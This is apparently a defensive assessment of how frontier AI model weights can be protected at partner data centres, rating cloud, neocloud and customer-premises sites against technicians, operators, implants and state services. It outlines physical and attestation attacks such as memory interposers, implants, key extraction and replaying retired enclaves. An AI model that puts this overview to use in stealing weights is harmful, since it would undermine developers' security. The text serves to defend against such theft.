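Cameras, door sensors and traffic recorders cost much less than resident staff, but they sit in the partner's building, where an operator could replay old footage or move a server out of view. Each sensor therefore needs its own signing key, protection against tampering and an inspector who checks that it points at the right machine.

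MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) explains that network taps are effective only if they intercept all or almost all communication with the accelerators. An operator that controls the building can look for a route the taps miss, such as a signal through the power supply. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes monitoring that could work with existing AI hardware, but it treats physical security as a prerequisite. Remote monitoring should therefore supplement guards rather than replace them.

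At an air-gapped site, a single video feed at 1 Mbit per second would use up the whole outbound allowance in the earlier example. The developer could place cameras outside the protected network, facing the doors, but would then see only who went in, not what they did inside.

#### Who should control the site

The developer should control the racks, because only this arrangement both keeps the partner's staff from touching the servers and puts a trusted person on site to notice if they try. For SL3 or SL4, a sensible combination is a locked room that only the developer can open, at least one of the developer's staff at every repair, remote monitoring between repairs, and independent inspectors for the parts of the building that the partner runs. If the partner refuses to let the developer's staff in, the developer should assume that the partner can do anything an operator with a laboratory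 can do.

For SL5, the developer or a government it trusts would need to run the whole building. A partner could then supply the land and electricity, but little else.

None of these arrangements can keep out the host government. The developer can still make forced entry less useful by having the alarm cut power to the servers, so that the intruders find encrypted files instead of a running model. The cut-off should be automatic, because an employee who cut the power in front of the police could go to prison.

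## Judging three kinds of partner site

A Blackwell server has the same hardware weaknesses at every site, but the risk varies with who can open the server, who controls the decryption key and who has something to lose if they get caught.

### What the service provider has to guarantee

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls every machine and network outside the TEE, including the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Their threat model also has each party treat the others as possible attackers, so the model's owner has to suspect the company that runs the servers.

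The design nevertheless depends on guarantees from that company:

- The hardware isolates the TEE's memory and computation from everything else on the machine.
- The attestation hardware measures software correctly, and nobody has leaked its private key.
- The provider's own operators have restricted access. This guarantee is optional.

Physical attacks threaten the second guarantee in particular. A provider could give it honestly without knowing that someone had stolen a key.

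Pattern Labs and Anthropic classify cold boot attacks and hardware altered before delivery as "systemic" risks, meaning that they come from the confidential computing components themselves rather than from mistakes in using them. They accept that some of these risks may be out of scope. To reduce them, they recommend watching for newly disclosed flaws, installing patches quickly and, at SL5, employing experts to look for unknown flaws. These measures work well for software, but no update will stop an interposer, so a developer that distrusts the provider's software still mostly depends on the provider to control who opens the servers.

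The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, has the more modest goal of reducing a platform owner's access until theft is "not an economically or logically viable attack". Current servers don't meet that goal for frontier weights, since an attack on server memory might cost about $180,000.

Providers can make the third guarantee more credible. Amazon designed the AWS Nitro System, the platform its cloud servers run on, to prevent operator access entirely. It promises this in its service terms, and an outside company has checked the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that such controls are otherwise hard for outsiders to verify. A reviewer should still ask whether the check covered people who physically open the servers as well as those who log in to them.

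The cloud provider should not hold the weight-decryption key. If the developer uses the provider's own key service, the provider has physical and network access to that service and could bypass the developer's policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this breaks the assurance, as does using any key service controlled by another party and protected only by software policies.

They also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the model. A request at any other time would then fail. This stops an attacker who forges attestation at a time of their choosing, but not one who waits for a scheduled restart or copies the weights from a virtual machine that already has the key.

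### What the developers commit to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the newest version on Anthropic's policy page on December 2.

Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections, named after the third of its AI Safety Levels. It recommends stronger security, roughly equivalent to RAND's SL4, for two kinds of model:

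- models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons
- models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams.

Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally, because a developer that stopped to improve its security might fall behind less careful competitors. Its own plan for automated research includes ambitious security research projects and logs of all critical AI development. Thiergart and colleagues set their draft one level higher, at SL5, for a company close to fully automating its research.

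The ASL-3 protections do not cover several of the attackers that matter at a partner site. In May 2025, Anthropic amended the standard to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report, says the protections cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop those excluded attackers.

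Whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders is disputed. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. On one reading, this definition covers a partner's technicians and executives, so Anthropic does not promise to stop them. On another, "insiders" are Anthropic's own staff, and the partner's staff come under Anthropic's rules for suppliers. The second reading would require Anthropic to defend against a much larger group. A reviewer should not approve a site until the developer has said in writing which reading applies.

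The risk report lists ten security controls, including limits on outbound data, two-person approval for access to weights and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. As ai.rud.is describes them, none would stop someone from opening a server and fitting an interposer. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them. Its 2024 plans included physical security tests and sweeps for listening devices, but their hardware-purchasing rules covered employees' computers, not AI servers.

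The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, so a model in the first group could meet the recommendation without any protection against a partner's technicians.

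The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires security controls for models that reach its "High" capability threshold but does not tie them to a RAND level, so it is hard to judge whether the controls are meant to stop a state or a partner's staff. Google and OpenAI revise their frameworks, so a reviewer should get the version in force on the day of approval and ask each company to classify the four attackers explicitly.

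### A large cloud company's own data centre

A developer using a large cloud can rent virtual machines and accelerators and build its own service on them, or it can let the cloud company run the service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services as examples of the second arrangement. The cloud company's technicians can touch the servers in both cases, but its software staff have more influence over what runs there in the second.

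If the cloud company also builds the software image, the developer cannot rule out a hidden function for exporting weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that the results match. This protects against dishonest software staff but not against someone with physical access to the server.

All three companies offer confidential computing on CPUs, but confidential Blackwell GPUs reached the public cloud later. According to NVIDIA, the first such service is a Google Cloud preview that uses the RTX PRO 6000. That GPU encrypts its external memory, which the B200 apparently does not. But each card has only 96 GB, so a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 11 cards, and the service better suits smaller models. Apple's use of Blackwell GPUs in Google's data centres is a larger deployment, though the company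 that owns the weights there also keeps its own record of the hardware.

A cloud company's confidential product doesn't prove that a particular frontier model runs on it. The developer can establish that the model does by refusing to release the key to any other configuration.

The cloud company normally employs or contracts the people who guard the building and repair the servers. Unlike many small operators, it can assign repairs and host administration to different people, and it may have its own root of trust, such as Google's Titan chip.

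A technician who works alone will therefore struggle at a well-run site. Two colleagues with the right jobs could still use DDRop. The company's fear of losing customers makes an attack ordered by management unlikely, but it would do little to restrain those two employees.

### A smaller GPU cloud or a shared building

Smaller GPU clouds, often called neoclouds, rent out AI servers and may keep them in a colocation building that someone else owns. The developer then depends on both the GPU cloud, which owns the servers, and the landlord, which controls the doors, power and cooling. The developer may also depend on a repair contractor.

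NVIDIA sells Confidential Bare Metal for neoclouds, large clouds and private companies, but none of the customer examples on its product page is at a neocloud. Apple's is at Google, while those of the voice AI company Deepgram and of Dell's partnership with SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, are on customers' premises. These stories are therefore little help in judging a neocloud's guards or repair procedures.

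Confidential Bare Metal can keep the neocloud's administrators out while the model is running, but not between tenancies. In a small company, one person may both repair and administer the servers, and so might not need an accomplice for a memory attack.

Anthropic's risk report, according to ai.rud.is, warns that the attack surface is growing as new computing capacity comes online at providers with uneven security. The report also describes how contractors at data-labelling companies got past access controls in April 2026. They used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. They did not get any weights, and Anthropic closed the route on the day it found out. The case shows that a supplier's staff can have useful access without the backing of a state or a laboratory.

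A neocloud that competes on price might also want to turn confidential mode off. Asad and Grunseid found that the mode reduced inference throughput by about 1% to 3% on well-configured B200 servers, but by 30% to 40% with some standard software settings. A partner that reports a loss of 35% probably has a configuration problem, and the developer should help fix it rather than relax the key-release policy.

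The developer may struggle even to list the people with physical access. The landlord's guards, the electricians and the technicians who do repairs for other tenants may all be able to reach the room. If the developer cannot get a complete list of their employers, it cannot decide whom to vet or escort.

### Gemini on a customer's premises

Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) runs Google's cloud services in a customer's own building. It lets banks, governments and other organisations use Google's Gemini models when they cannot send their data to a public cloud. Google Cloud says in its announcement that GDC "takes care of infrastructure management". In the same announcement, NVIDIA says the models run with confidential computing on its DGX B200 and HGX B200 systems, which Dell supplies. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* says its PowerEdge XE9780 servers go directly into customers' data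 centres.

Google owns the model and supplies the cloud software, so it doesn't have to worry that another company's cloud software will leak the weights. But the customer owns the building and can reach the servers, which makes the customer the operator in the attacker matrix.

Each site could also hold the whole model on a single eight-GPU server. The DGX B200, one such server, uses fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors, a family that Intel lists as affected by TEE.fail. A customer with a laboratory could therefore try to extract the CPU's attestation key without touching the GPU.

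Dell also promises customers "complete control over data residency, network policies and security protocols". This makes sense for a bank that wants to protect its documents, but Google needs some control over the same network to protect Gemini's weights. A limit on outbound data does not protect the weights from a customer who can change that limit.

The location of the key service matters even more. At a connected site, Google could run the key service and the verifier in its own buildings and refuse suspicious requests. Google also sells an air-gapped version of GDC, which works without connecting to Google or the internet. An air-gapped site must be able to restart the model by itself, so whatever it needs to obtain the decryption key must be kept on site or be brought by a visitor. Even if a security module held the key, Google would not see a forged request when it happened.

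A reviewer should get Google's answers to four questions before accepting a GDC site as evidence for a similar deployment:

1. Who can change the policy that releases the key?
2. Which machine checks the attestation, and who can open that machine?
3. Who replaces a failed memory module or GPU, and who watches?
4. Can the customer move a server without Google finding out?

Most customers have little reason to attack the hardware. A bank that already pays for Gemini would gain much less from stealing it than a rival AI company would, and the bank's regulator might punish the theft severely. However, governments are among the customers most likely to want an air-gapped system. If the customer is a foreign defence ministry, the operator, the host government and the state service could all be the same attacker.

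The risk of theft and the cost of staffing also grow with the number of sites. If a developer had 50 customer sites and each had an independent 1% chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 40%. One theft is enough to lose the model permanently. Staffing a room around the clock at all 50 sites would cost about $75 million a year, at the earlier estimate of $1.5 million per site. A developer that wants many customers on these terms would have to rely on locked rooms and visits for repairs, or send only models whose theft it could tolerate.

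### Ratings and verdicts

The ratings and verdicts here are this assessment's own, and RAND, NVIDIA and Google have not endorsed them. "Stopped" means the attacker should not be able to get the weights with any publicly known method. "Harder" means the arrangement adds a significant obstacle but the attack could still work. "Unaddressed" means nothing in the arrangement reliably prevents or deters the attack.

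The first three columns apply when the developer controls the key service and lists the approved CPUs and GPUs. The last column applies when any of these sites also has a solid-walled room that only the developer can open, and the developer's staff do or supervise every repair.

| Attacker | Large cloud | Smaller GPU cloud or shared building | Customer's premises | With a developer-controlled room |
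|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | Harder: repair and administration are separate jobs | Unaddressed if one person does both jobs | Unaddressed if the customer's staff do repairs | Stopped, unless the developer's own staff are dishonest |
| Operator with a laboratory | Harder: the company has a lot to lose | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Harder: the operator would have to break in or measure from outside |
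| Implant | Harder if the company checks its hardware independently | Unaddressed | Unaddressed: a named customer's order is easy to target | Unaddressed until someone inspects the servers |
| State service | Harder for a foreign state, unaddressed for the host state | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Harder for a foreign state, unaddressed for the host state |

Without the room, no site reliably stops even the technician. The room makes the biggest difference at a small operator's site or a customer's premises, where the other safeguards are weakest.

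| Site | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | Approve with conditions | Refuse on current hardware | Refuse |
| Smaller GPU cloud or shared building | Approve only with a developer-controlled room | Refuse on current hardware | Refuse |
| Customer's premises | Approve only with a developer-controlled room | Refuse on current hardware | Refuse |

A large cloud can reach SL3 without a separate room if the developer's staff attend every repair and the company lets outsiders check its records. This assumes that the company's incentives rule out an attack by management. Those incentives are too uncertain at the other two sites, so they need a separate room that keeps the operator away from the servers. At all three sites, SL3 also requires inspecting the servers before they go into service, because someone could have fitted a simple memory implant earlier.

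**SL4.** The servers do not meet RAND's condition that the TEE protect against physical attacks. A developer-controlled room in a large cloud's data centre comes closest to compensating for this, and is a sensible precaution for a developer working towards SL4. However, it does not provide four independent layers of security, and an implant may already be in the room when it is first locked. This assessment could change if a company sold a tamper-responsive enclosure for a whole AI server and independent laboratories failed to defeat it. The site would still need to meet RAND's other conditions.

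An ordinary partner site cannot meet SL5 because it cannot stop a top-priority state operation. A purpose-built inference data centre of the kind RAND proposes might eventually do so, but not if a partner runs it.

A site's security level describes which attackers it can stop, so customers' premises don't meet SL3 just because a hospital is very unlikely to buy interposers. That low likelihood is a fair argument for accepting the risk with a less capable model.

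### Evidence to demand before approval

The NVIDIA product page says that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself". A reviewer therefore needs evidence from more than one company about the whole site.

| Evidence | Who should supply it | What it should establish |
|---|---|---|
| A list of specific physical attacks, each marked in or out of scope | NVIDIA and the CPU maker | Which attacks the site has to stop by other means |
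| A diagram of the key service and verifier | The developer | Where both run, and who can edit their policies or approve new measurements |
| Refusal tests, run in front of the reviewer | The developer | That the key service rejects unlisted chips, debug mode, a GPU with confidential mode off and retired software images |
| A reproducible build, or a comparison of the source code with the finished program | The developer and an outside auditor | That the approved image contains only the code that people reviewed |
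| Names of all employers whose staff can reach the servers, including the landlord and repair contractors | The partner | Whom the developer has to vet, escort or keep out |
| Twelve months of repair, removal and disposal records | The partner, with checks by an auditor | That every server and part is accounted for |
| Inspection results and reference images | The server maker and an independent inspector | That the memory slots and boards match the approved design |
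| Legal advice on the host country and each company involved | Independent lawyers | Which governments can demand access, and whether the partner may report it |

The refusal tests should include retired images because an attacker can start an old version of the developer's software that has a known flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The CPU correctly reports the old version, but if the key service still approves that version, it releases the key, and the attacker can use the flaw to take the weights. The developer has to remove retired versions from the approved list, particularly those retired for security reasons.

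Documents do not show whether an escort would notice an extra part, so the reviewer should also commission a physical test. During an ordinary repair, a trusted tester can fit a harmless dummy between a memory module and its socket, then see whether anyone finds it before the server returns to service. Finding one dummy proves little, but finding all ten in ten tests, on different dates and with different staff, would be reasonably convincing. A site that normally caught seven out of ten would catch ten in a row only about 3% of the time.

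The reviewer should repeat the test and renew the approval at least once a year. A new landlord, repair contractor, processor model or public attack should trigger a review sooner.

### Findings that should force a refusal

Each of the following is enough to refuse a site at SL3 or above, however good the rest of the evidence looks:

- The partner can obtain the weight-decryption key or change the policy that releases it.
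- The verifier accepts any genuine CPU or GPU instead of a list of individual chips.
- The partner's staff can open a server, or take one away, without anyone from outside the company present.
- The site uses AMD Milan processors, or Intel TDX without cryptographic integrity.
- Someone opened an approved server unobserved, and its CPU is still on the approved list with the same attestation key.
- The partner cannot account for a missing server, GPU or memory module.
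- The partner refuses unannounced inspections or will not agree to report security incidents where the law allows it.
- The developer's own security policy excludes the partner's staff, and no other control covers them.
- The host government is one of the attackers that the developer has to stop.

The developer and the partner can correct most of these and apply again. If the problem is the host government, the developer has to choose another country or keep the model at home.
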